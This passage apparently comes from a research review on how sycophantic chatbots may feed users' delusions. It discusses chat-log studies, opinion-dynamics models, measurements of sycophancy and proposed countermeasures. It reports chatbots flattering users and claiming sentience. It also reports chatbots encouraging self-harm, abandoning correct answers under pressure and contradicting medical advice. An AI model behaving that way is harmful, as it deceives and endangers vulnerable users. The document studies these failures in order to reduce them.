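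This is a problem for explanations that blame sycophancy alone. Mehta and colleagues treat sycophancy as the two pathways between the parties, with the chatbot mirroring the user and the user taking encouragement from the chatbot. A developer could weaken the mirroring and still have a chatbot that keeps repeating what it said earlier. The formal models also leave out this repetition. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who voices a doubt immediately gets support for it. A chatbot that sticks to its earlier claims would instead argue against the doubt, which would make a spiral harder to leave.

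Sycophancy may still start the process. A chatbot that has never endorsed a delusion has no earlier endorsement to be consistent with, and the user's messages have the strongest immediate effect on what it says. The two explanations also overlap, because a chatbot that repeats its earlier claims to a user who believes them is agreeing with that user.

The estimate of self-influence may be too high as well. The statistical model uses one baseline for all of a participant's conversations, whether about a recipe or a conscious machine. A conversation about a conscious machine will contain many endorsements because of its topic, and the model can only count that clustering as the influence of earlier messages.

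*DelusionEval* partly tests whether a chatbot's earlier replies determine its later ones. Moore and colleagues replayed real chats to newer models, showing each model the original chatbot's replies as its own. The share of new replies with delusional content ranged from 11% for GPT-5.4 mini to 70% for one version of Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.4 at 16% and GPT-4o at 50%. A delusional history therefore doesn't force a chatbot to continue in the same way, and some newer models are much better at breaking with it.

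### What the chatbots said

Recording only whether a message endorses a delusion leaves out most of its content. A companion study of the same 19 people, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), looked for 28 kinds of behaviour in the messages. About half of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of whether AI is sentient.

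More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. This broad measure includes summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of messages. Such summaries can be harmless, but users may mistake them for independent support.

The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that their idea was the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In the averaging model, a user becomes more extreme only if the chatbot exaggerates in this way. The logs aren't enough to calculate g, the exaggeration factor, because nobody measured how strongly the users had stated the same ideas.

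The chatbots also encouraged users to see them as people. They implied that they were sentient or had feelings in 21.2% of their messages, and to all but one participant. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to express it too and to claim sentience within the next three messages. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

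After the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages at a similar point. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send and receive them. If the first explanation is right, chatbots can increase the number of turns over which small pushes add up, as well as the size of each push.

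The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages in the logs. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide.

### How far to trust the estimates

Some of the 19 people came forward because they felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and relatives shared the logs of others. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. So the estimates describe how conversations went among people who became deluded, not among chatbot users in general. They can't show how often long conversations lead to delusions, or whether the four pathways would look different in people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well.

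The labels are also imperfect. When Mehta and colleagues compared them with the majority view of three human raters, about a third of the user messages labelled as delusional were not, and the labelling model missed a fifth of those that were. Random errors would usually make the pathways look weaker than they are. But the model was also given the three messages before each one it labelled. If a chatbot had just endorsed a delusion, the model may have been more likely to label an ambiguous reply from the user as an endorsement, which would make the influence look stronger than it is.

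The model behind these half-lives also can't show a belief growing from week to week, because it resets every z to zero at the start of each conversation. Only the person's baseline carries over, and it stays the same throughout their log. In the model, someone who had believed for weeks that their chatbot was conscious would begin each new chat with no influence from the previous ones. These resets are frequent, since the 19 people had 4,761 conversations with a median length of only 14 messages.

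Influence carries over from one conversation to the next. One participant saved a message that a chatbot had written to preserve its personality and pasted it into several new conversations. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on earlier chats.

The half-life of 0.81 turns therefore describes how long a chatbot's message affects what the user writes next. It doesn't mean that half of the user's belief disappears in that time, since people can stop mentioning a belief without giving it up. For the same reason, the decay rates don't directly measure r, the share of a push on the user's belief that survives each turn.

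### Would the delusions have grown anyway?

Some psychiatrists suspect that chatbots supply the content of delusions that would have developed anyway. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, set out the arguments on both sides. They note that existing case reports can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of other risk factors. They also cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among so many users, some would become psychotic even if chatbots had no effect.

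On the other side, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that chatbots differ from the radios and televisions that featured in earlier delusions, because a chatbot answers and helps to develop the belief. Patients also mostly have delusions, with little of the hallucination or disorganised speech that often accompanies psychosis. This pattern seems unusual, but it doesn't establish a separate cause.

The likelihood-ratio test is evidence against one version of the sceptical view, in which the chatbot only echoes the user and its replies carry no further information about what the user will write, but it can't rule out a subtler version. Suppose a user already believes that they are under surveillance but only hints at it. The chatbot responds by saying outright that someone is watching them, and the user then says so too. The labels would show the chatbot endorsing the delusion first and the user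 following, although the user's belief never changed. Mehta and colleagues accept that an unmeasured cause of this kind could produce their result.

Another set of reports covers more people in less detail. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project by affected people or their friends and relatives. Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the accounts clearly described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The true number may be higher, because some accounts may have left validation out.

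Only 5.9% of the accounts mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, but the form for friends and relatives, who wrote nearly half of the accounts, didn't ask about diagnoses. The figure is therefore weak evidence that chatbots produce delusions in people with no such history. Among people who described their own experience, 8.4% had previously been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and 54.7% had some psychiatric diagnosis.

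Among the 86 accounts that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025, soon after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o and the introduction of memory across chats. These changes may have contributed, but Morrin and colleagues caution that chatbot use was also growing. Their survey opened in August 2025, so it would probably have collected many recent cases even if the chatbots had not changed.

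A chatbot can also make a delusion worse without having started it. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department with drug-induced mania. His chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The drugs may have started the episode, but the chatbot could still have made him more convinced of his delusions or less willing to accept treatment. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) likewise propose that a person's vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements.

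This distinction matters because unusual beliefs are fairly common. Mehta and colleagues point out that clinically serious delusions differ from milder ones mainly in how strongly people hold them, how much they think about them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot that increased only these things could turn an odd idea into an illness without having created the idea.

Simulated users let researchers vary what a chatbot says without putting anyone at risk. *AI Psychosis* compared simulations of 1,166 Reddit users who often wrote about experiences such as paranoia or feeling unreal with simulations of similar users who didn't write about mental health. GPT-5-nano imitated each person based on five of their posts and talked to one of three chatbots for 34 turns. A separate program scored each message from 0 to 1 by how closely its language resembled posts from the first group.

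The scores of the simulated users in the first group rose by about 0.02 per turn, while those in the comparison group fell by about 0.01. The researchers then repeated the conversations but told the chatbot the user's current score before each reply. This time, the first group's scores fell by about 0.02 per turn with all three chatbots. Because the simulated users were otherwise the same, the growth in delusional language must have depended on the chatbots' replies, at least in this setting.

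*AI Psychosis* makes no clinical claims, and its simulated users may not react as real people would. GPT-5-nano, which plays the user, has no real conviction, so it may become more cautious when the chatbot does. A person who is sure that they are under surveillance might distrust the chatbot instead. The score also measures wording, so it may fall when a chatbot merely changes the subject.

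## How well do the models predict real conversations?

The models correctly predict the direction of some effects, but nobody has shown that they can forecast how far a person's belief will move in a long conversation. The averaging models closely fit some conversations among language models, but this is weak evidence about people. The Bayesian models need a value for π, the chance that a reply is sycophantic, and the available measurements range from about 0.24 to 0.87.

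### Fits to conversations among language models

Long records of people's changing opinions are scarce, so several researchers have tested averaging models on language models that talk to one another. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, gave five copies of a model different opinions of a fictional person called Noah and had them exchange short messages for 20 rounds. A separate program scored how positive each message was. The researchers then found the weights that best reproduced each round's scores from the previous round's. For the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they also kept each agent's initial opinion in its prompt. The table shows the total remaining error, where 0 is a perfect fit.

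| Language model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.009 | 0.115 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.107 | 0.277 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.328 | 0.567 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.468 | 0.978 |
| Mistral Large | 1.103 | 1.653 |

If these are sums of squared errors, as the fitting method implies, the DeGroot model's predictions were typically off by about 0.01 for DeepSeek V3's scores and about 0.11 for Mistral Large's. He et al. suspect that Mistral Large combines other agents' views by a different rule.

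This was an easy test. The researchers judged each fit on the same 20 rounds they had used to produce it, and the DeGroot model had 20 adjustable weights to fit 95 scores. The prompt also told agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. If a group agrees early and stops changing, almost any model will fit it.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, ran a harder test by predicting conversations they had not used to fit the models. Groups of 30 agents running on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models predicted these conversations about equally badly. Adding a constant pull towards one opinion, the same for every agent, cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.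 This pull made up 17–37% of each update, while anchoring never exceeded 4%. For some combinations of language model and topic, a version in which the agents ignored one another predicted best.

The constant pull resembles m, the chatbot's unbiased position in the two-party averaging model. If chatbots have a similar pull when they talk to people, it would limit how far a user can shift a chatbot's position. But Probine and colleagues warn that the pull may also reflect the prompts and the way they scored opinions.

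Neither study could have detected a runaway belief, because both required the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. That constraint keeps r, the share of a push that survives each turn, from rising above 1, so a good fit is not evidence against compounding.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports the closest fit, but the experiment was built to produce it. In groups where some agents were stubborn, the Friedkin–Johnsen model explained 93–99% of the variation in final beliefs (R² = 0.93–0.99). The researchers stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model and updated it by a Friedkin–Johnsen rule. The language model only put the number into words and converted other agents' words back into numbers. The fit shows that the rule can still predict beliefs when agents exchange them in words, but not that language models change their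 minds this way.

Each model distorted beliefs differently in translation. Easily influenced agents should have settled at their average initial belief of 0.50. They did with GPT-5.4, but settled at 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The GPT models exaggerated both sides, so their errors largely cancelled. Claude exaggerated mainly one side, and Llama shifted every belief in the same direction, so their errors added up over the rounds.

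Anchoring prevented much of this distortion. By the paper's formula, the stubborn agents permanently gave 83% of the weight to their initial opinion, and the easily influenced ones gave it 3%. Groups with stubborn agents ended close to the predicted beliefs on all four models. The same small bias in each message can therefore overwhelm an easily influenced listener while barely affecting a stubborn one.

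The distortion also gives a rough value for g, the exaggeration factor. When a Claude agent held a belief of 0.35, listeners received it as 0.24. Its distance from neutral (0.5) grew from 0.15 to 0.26, so g was about 1.7. This estimate comes from one mild belief on one side of one topic, and the belief was the agent's own, not a user's.

Values fitted to one language model may not hold for another. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. The agents' opinions changed in different ways depending on which of two language models they ran on, even though the networks were comparable.

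There is even less reason to expect the values to hold for people. A language model's opinions depend on its training and prompt, and it doesn't forget, have doubts or talk to a friend between messages as a person might. Probine and colleagues say they don't claim that their results describe human opinions, and the belief-layer paper includes a similar warning. These fits may help describe the chatbot's side of a conversation, but evidence from users is needed to describe theirs.

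### Can anyone measure π?

Chandra and colleagues cite *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) for their order-of-magnitude estimate that π is 50–70%. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions and then disputed the models' answers. The challenges ranged from a plain contradiction to an argument with a fabricated citation.

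Fanous and colleagues counted any change between a right and a wrong answer as sycophancy, and found it in 58.2% of 15,345 replies. But the chatbot moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 43.5% of replies, and from right to wrong in only 14.7%. A fair chatbot would also correct a mistake when someone pointed it out, so the 58.2% is not an estimate of π.

The 14.7% understates how often the chatbots gave up a right answer, because it is a share of all replies, including those that followed a wrong answer. At least 43.5% of the replies followed a wrong answer, so at most 56.5% followed a right one. The chatbots therefore gave up at least 26% of their right answers.

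Even this figure measures something different from π. In the test, the chatbot had to reverse an answer it had already given, whereas a chatbot responding to a user's hunch has no earlier answer to reverse. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that a reply can also pass the test if it keeps the right answer but praises the user without reason or is too lenient about their assumptions. For both reasons, π could be higher than 26%. But few users invent citations to win an argument, so everyday pressure may produce less sycophancy.

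The result also depends heavily on the model and the details of the test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three small open models, using newer models to write the challenges and grade the answers. The three models switched from right to wrong answers at rates of 42.6% to 67.9%. When users described their background and beliefs and then asked about a matter of opinion, the models sided with them 92–94% of the time.

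The next table shows these measurements as values of π. Where a fair chatbot would support the user about half the time, the author calculates π as twice the observed share minus 1. The last row uses the ordinary chatbot's arguments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 62% of which favoured the user's leaning. The right-hand column gives the share of undecided users who would ever become 99% sure of a falsehood, according to the exact solution of Chandra and colleagues' model.

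| Measurement | Implied π | Users who ever reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval, all changes | 0.58 | 35% |
| SycEval, right answers given up | at least 0.26 | at least 14% |
| Small open models, right to wrong | 0.43 to 0.68 | 27% to 39% |
| Small open models, opinions | 0.83 to 0.87 | 45% to 46% |
| Arguments in 30 decision tasks | 0.24 | 12% |

π probably varies with the kind of conversation. A chatbot may be firm about arithmetic but agree with almost anything about politics. To forecast one kind of conversation, researchers would have to measure π there, for example by recording which relevant facts a chatbot mentions to users who lean in opposite directions. The last row comes closest to this.

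### Confidence, accuracy and spread

Both Bayesian models predict that users will become more confident without becoming more accurate. The number-sequence experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* supports this prediction. The decision experiment supports it only partly, because its ordinary chatbot increased users' accuracy as well as their confidence.

The prediction that confidence keeps growing has less support. Confidence stayed flat or fell in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, although the topics changed between sessions. In the decision experiment, people became surer of their exact choice after using the ordinary chatbot, but no surer that the side they first leaned towards was right.

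The models also predict that users who lean in opposite directions will move apart. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the gap in log-odds between two users near 50% grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.2π per round. With the table's π of 0.24, the gap would widen by about a quarter in four or five rounds. In the experiment, the gap between people's choices instead narrowed by about a fifth.

Yet the model predicts the effect of *extra* sycophancy well. In the more sycophantic version, 77% of arguments favoured the user's leaning, which implies a π of about 0.55. The model then predicts a gap about 30% wider than with the ordinary chatbot, and the observed gap was 23% wider. The match is this close partly by luck, because Chandra and colleagues chose the strength of each fact arbitrarily and because people's choices are not the same as beliefs measured in log-odds. Still, it suggests that the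 model describes the effect of sycophancy reasonably well but omits something that acts in the opposite direction.

The model probably omits the fact that opposing arguments are more often new to the user. Suppose a user already knows 70% of the arguments for their view and 30% of those against it. If a chatbot favours that view by drawing 62 supporting arguments and 38 opposing ones, about 19 of the supporting arguments and 27 of the opposing ones will be new to the user, so most of the new information will go against their view.

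The experiment suggests an even stronger imbalance. By the earlier estimate, a chatbot would leave the gap unchanged if 80% of its arguments supported the user, which implies that an opposing argument moved people about four times as much as a supporting one. As further explanations, Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that mild flattery may make people more willing to accept a counterargument, and that people may discount praise they expect from a chatbot.

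However, new arguments eventually run out. If a chatbot has raised every objection by turn 10, it can only repeat them at turn 100, and users who count repetition as evidence will then hear mostly support. A short chat could therefore moderate a belief that a much longer one would make more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who use AI at least weekly moved further towards the middle than others, but using AI often for many purposes is different from having a long conversation about one idea.

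A harmless average can also hide rare, extreme cases. For example, 1,000 people might give a false claim a 30% chance of being true before talking to a chatbot. If 999 of them drop to 25% afterwards and one rises to 99%, the average falls to 25.1%, so the chatbot appears to have helped. At a rate of one extreme reaction per thousand people, an experiment with 1,500 people would have a 22% chance of including none. Among the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week by February 2026, about 900,000 would react that way.

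The results of the decision experiment are therefore compatible with the reports of delusional spirals. People may differ in how strongly they are anchored and how many other sources they consult, which would explain both findings if r is below 1 for most people and above 1 for a few. No study has measured r for individual users.

### Longer conversations and thresholds

The 25-turn tests by Tang and colleagues showed that short tests understate how often chatbots give way. It is unknown whether short tests also understate changes in users' beliefs, because experiments on people have not run long enough.

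Long conversations may be uncommon even among people who become deluded. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, half of the conversations had at most 14 messages, but the average was about 82, which implies that the longer half contained more than nine tenths of all the messages. A study that sampled conversations at random would mostly examine short ones and miss the long ones where these users spent most of their time.

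Some theorists expect the chatbot to become more sycophantic as a conversation continues. Ghosh and colleagues describe a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the chatbot mostly became less likely to give way on a given turn, contrary to what this model might suggest. But their simulated user was arguing with the chatbot, so the tests don't show how it would respond to an increasingly pleased user.

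No evidence yet establishes a threshold beyond which a belief sustains itself. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* predicts one, but its position depends on quantities that nobody has measured. In the belief-layer paper, no tipping point appeared as the share of agents who never changed their minds rose from 5% to 40%, but the paper's update rule makes a tipping point impossible, so this result isn't evidence against one. The mutual influence in the logs of deluded users could also occur above or below a threshold.

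### An experiment that could tell the models apart

In a decisive experiment, researchers would set the chatbot's bias instead of estimating it. They could collect true facts for and against a harmless claim that most people know little about, such as that an old map is a forgery. The chatbot would choose from these facts by a fixed rule, leaning further towards the user's view the more strongly the user expressed it.

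Everyone would talk to this chatbot for 40 turns. The researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. One would receive ten extra facts on one side during turns 1–10, another would receive them during turns 31–40, and a comparison group would receive none. If each extra fact pushes belief by 0.05 log-odds, the earlier formula predicts the following differences from the comparison group at turn 40.

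| How pushes combine | Extra facts in turns 1–10 | Extra facts in turns 31–40 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth fades each turn | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Pushes add | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total also grows 5% a turn | 2.72 | 0.63 |

Early facts should have less effect than late ones if pushes fade, the same effect if they add up, and more if they compound, so researchers could distinguish the three patterns without knowing the exact size of the push. If final beliefs had a standard deviation of 1 log-odds unit, about 160 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the first row.

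Early facts could also have more effect because people become set in their views. To check this, the researchers would repeat the experiment with a chatbot that ignored the user's view when choosing its other facts. If early facts had a larger effect only when the chatbot responded to the user's view, feedback between user and chatbot would be the likely cause.

The researchers should record beliefs every five turns for a random half of the participants and only at the end for the rest, to see whether asking repeatedly changes the answers. They should also spread the conversation over at least a week. In real life, people sleep, forget and talk to others between sessions, all of which could lower r. Forty turns would still be too few to detect weak compounding, because early and late facts have similar effects when r is within 1% of 1. A test might need hundreds of turns in that case.

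Modellers should register their forecasts before seeing the results. They could estimate each model's parameters from the first ten turns, then use it to predict turn 40, including the average belief, the spread and the share of people above 99%. Otherwise, they could make almost any outcome fit by adjusting π, anchoring or the rate of fading afterwards. The forecasts should also have to beat a simple baseline, such as assuming that everyone's belief stays where it was at turn 10, because a model without any social influence sometimes predicted best in Probine and colleagues' results.

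An experiment of this size could not test predictions about outcomes that affect one person in a thousand, and it would be wrong to recruit people at risk of psychosis. To study those cases, an AI company could draw a random sample of users with very long conversations and compare those who developed delusions with those who didn't. That would provide the comparison group that the existing logs lack, although it wouldn't show what caused any difference.

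## Which countermeasures do the models suggest, and do they work?

The formal models suggest that weakening the feedback between user and chatbot would help, and several ways of doing so make chatbots less sycophantic in tests. But nobody has tested whether any of them stops a person's belief from growing stronger over a long conversation. The table shows what each measure changes and how far researchers have tested it.

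| Measure | What it changes | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|
| Saying only true things | The chatbot's replies | In simulation only |
| Warning users | How the user interprets replies | In simulation only |
| Training and instructions against sycophancy | The chatbot's replies | On chatbots, and on people in short chats |
| Rephrasing statements as questions | What the chatbot responds to | On chatbots only |
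| Evidence chosen without regard to the user's view | The chatbot's replies | On people in a five-minute task, and on chatbots |
| Fresh chats and limits on memory | What the chatbot knows of earlier messages | On chatbots only |
| Monitoring across turns | When the chatbot becomes more careful | On chatbots only |
| Correcting in small steps | How far a reply is from the user's view | Not tested |

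### Saying only true things

Developers can reduce false statements by having a chatbot look up sources and cite them. Chandra and colleagues simulated a perfect version of this, a factual sycophant that never invents anything. Like their other bots, it looks at two facts each round. It reports one that supports the user if it can, but if both go against the user, it has to report one of them. Fewer users became certain of the false answer than with a bot that could invent facts. The share of users who did still rose with π, the chance that a reply is sycophantic, and even at π = 0.1 it was significantly higher than with an impartial bot.

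The next table gives the author's calculation of the share of users who would ever become 99% sure of the false answer if the conversation had no time limit.

| π | Bot that can invent facts | Bot limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

This protection depends on the bot having only two facts to choose from, a number that Chandra and colleagues picked for convenience. The chance that at least one of two facts supports the false answer is 64%, so the bot still regularly contradicts a user who voices that answer. With five facts the chance is 92%, and with ten it is 99.4%. A truthful bot with ten facts would therefore mislead users almost as often as one that makes things up. A chatbot that searches the web usually has far more than ten.

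### Warning users

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic. This user starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates their estimate of π and their belief about the question together. If the bot keeps agreeing with whatever they say, they conclude that it is sycophantic and give its replies less weight.

Warned users became certain of the false answer much less often than unwarned users at every value of π. Their rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It declined from 0.6 upward, because users soon become sceptical when the bias is so obvious. A moderately sycophantic bot is therefore more dangerous to a warned user than an extreme one, since it gives enough honest replies for the user to keep trusting it.

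The remaining risk is small in absolute terms. This user is right about everything except the value of π, so the limit on how often a well-informed Bayesian goes wrong still applies. The author calculates that at most about 1% of warned users can become 99% sure of the falsehood, averaged evenly over all values of π. Chandra and colleagues warn that small rates still matter across many users, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

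Combining the two measures gives an odd result. For a warned user, a bot limited to true facts causes more false certainty than one that can invent them. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths leave fainter statistical traces. Suppose a user tests a bot with π = 0.5 by opening many separate chats, leaning towards the false answer in half of them and the true answer in the other half. A bot that invents facts supports the false answer in 70% of its first replies to one group and 20% to the other, so about 12 chats per group would usually reveal the bias. For a truthful bot, the figures are 52% and 28%, and the user would need about 60 chats per group. (These calculations are the author's own.)

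A warned user also has good reason to keep listening to a truthful bot. If a fully sycophantic bot can invent facts, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right. If it can't, its agreement shows that at least one of the two facts supports the user, which should multiply their odds by 1.31, compared with 1.5 for a fact chosen at random. But the user will update too far if they underestimate π.

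Real warnings would probably work less well than simulated ones. The simulated user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, while a real user would learn from a website notice only that the chatbot may be too agreeable. Enke found that even people who know exactly how information was filtered often fail to correct for it. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people noticed a chatbot's sycophancy and considered it acceptable or even desirable.

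Distrust slows learning if the chatbot is honest. In this model, a user talking to an impartial bot goes from 50% to 99% confidence in the truth in about 57 turns on average. If a warning led the user to give each reply half its proper weight, this would take about 113 turns.

### Making the chatbot less agreeable

Developers can reduce π itself by training the chatbot differently. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal advice. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in those where they didn't.

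Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios with the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy. Claude gave two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. In a test described below, the resulting model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Anthropic doesn't know how much of the improvement came from these scenarios, because much else changed between the two models.

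In Chandra and colleagues' model, halving sycophancy (π) from 0.5 to 0.25 would reduce the share of unwarned users who ever become certain of the falsehood from 31% to about 13%. But halving the push helps less if pushes compound, as in the earlier log-odds example.

A more direct way to weaken the feedback is to hide the user's conviction from the chatbot. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this. The researchers wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in how certain the user sounded, whether the claim was positive or negative, and whether they began with "I" or "the user". Two language models scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

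Statements drew much more sycophancy than questions, which drew almost none. Among statements, sycophancy rose with the certainty expressed, from plain statements to "I believe that" to "I am convinced that". This is direct evidence for one way agreement could compound, in which a more convinced user writes more assertively and so gets stronger agreement. However, the increase from "I believe that" to "I am convinced that" was only about a tenth of the increase from plain statements to "I believe that", so this effect may weaken once a user has started stating opinions.

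The researchers then had a model turn statements into questions before answering. The figures below, which the author converted from the researchers' estimates, show how much each method reduced the odds of a reply scoring above any given level.

| Method | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic | 1.9 times lower |
| The chatbot rephrases the statement, then answers | 2.6 times lower |
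| A separate model rephrases it and passes on only the question | 5.4 times lower |

Replacing "I believe" with "the user believes" helped much less, and less than simply telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic.

Part of the benefit may be an artifact of the measure, because a question contains no opinion to agree with. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether the replies became more accurate. It also tested only single turns. In a long chat, a chatbot that rephrases the latest message can still see the user's opinions in earlier ones. A separate model could hide those opinions by passing on only a neutral question, but the chatbot would then lose details it needs to give good advice. Dubois and colleagues also warn that rephrasing could change the user's meaning or make replies less empathetic when someone wants support.

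Pulipaka and colleagues found that instructions to put accuracy first can make models colder, but better instructions can avoid much of this. When they asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 25% without any rise in coldness. They had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even under the stricter instruction to put accuracy first, no model stuck to its original position when the user had good evidence against it.

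### Evidence that doesn't depend on the user

In the Bayesian models, users go wrong because the evidence they receive depends on what they already believe. The remedy is to choose evidence without regard to their views. Of the measures in this section, this one has the best support from experiments with people. In Batista and Griffiths's short number-sequence experiment, far more participants found the rule when they were given random examples.

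In the echo-trap model, outside evidence can also free a user from a self-sustaining belief, provided that the chatbot doesn't select it to please them. The model's balanced user returns to 50% from any starting point when the chatbot's push has a strength of 0.9. If the chatbot also cites sources that favour the user's view in proportion to how strongly they hold it, with a weight of 0.3, the total push rises to 1.2, which is above the tipping point, and the user settles near 74% or 26%. Citations can therefore make the problem worse while making the chatbot look more reliable. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* recommends checking where information comes from as well as whether it is true.

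Good evidence can also help a chatbot return to correct answers. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user insist on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then ask the chatbot to ignore the earlier pressure. Across seven small open models, 37% of the answers were then correct, compared with 93% when the prompt also included trusted evidence. This is a best case, because Shnaidman built the evidence from the answer key. A real chatbot would have to find the evidence itself, and might search for whatever supports the user.

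One way to prevent that would be to search before the chatbot sees the user's opinion. A separate model could turn the user's message into a neutral question, retrieve sources for it and pass them on. The chatbot could still emphasise the sources the user would like, but it would no longer control which ones the user could see.

### Clearing the chatbot's history

In the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbots' own earlier messages had the strongest influence on whether they kept endorsing delusions. If this influence is causal, clearing those messages should help a lot.

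Shnaidman compared several ways of clearing the effects of pressure. Each of the seven models answered 500 questions from each of two sets, one about common misconceptions and one covering harder academic subjects, which made 14 combinations of model and question set. A combination counted as recovered only if the model's answers closely matched, on five measures, those it gave without earlier pressure.

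| Method | Combinations recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| User asks the chatbot to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| User admits that the earlier claim was wrong | 2 |
| System message says the earlier claims may be wrong | 2 |
| Chatbot checks its own answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Statement of the facts and task replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Removing all messages with pressure, or starting afresh | 14 |

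The 25-turn tests ended when the chatbot first gave in, so they left open whether it would return to the truth once the user stopped insisting. Chatbots often don't return fully, but how far they return varies widely. On the harder questions, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% before the pressure, 92% after it and 75% after the user asked it to start over. On the misconceptions, the figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 10%, 93% and 11%, so the request to start over removed nearly all of the effect.

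Starting afresh is almost guaranteed a perfect score, since the model then sees nearly the same text as before the pressure. The more useful finding is that removing only some of the pressure isn't enough. In the five combinations with the largest lasting effects, the pressure raised the probability of the wrong answer by 46 percentage points. Removing the medium and strong pressure still left an increase of 28 points, which disappeared only when the mildest messages were removed too. Shnaidman notes that the history contained both the user's insistence and the model's own wrong answers, so the experiment can't show which of them influenced the model.

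Starting a new chat doesn't always give a fresh start, because many products save short notes about the user and insert them into later chats. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three such memory systems. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked the chatbot a related question. They counted how often a model that had originally been right switched to the answer the misconception implied. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole earlier conversation, but 18% to 41% when given only the notes. On science questions, it switched 1.1% of the time with the whole conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with only the notes.

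So someone who opens a new chat to get a second opinion may get a more sycophantic answer than they would in the old one. The notes tend to preserve what the user believed and leave out the chatbot's objections. With one system, Mem0, sycophancy on moral questions was 44% if the chatbot had supported the misconception, 42% if it had challenged it, and 7% if the user had accepted the correction. Admitting a mistake helped much more here than in Shnaidman's test, perhaps because the notes recorded the user's new view, while Shnaidman's small models still had the whole argument in their context.

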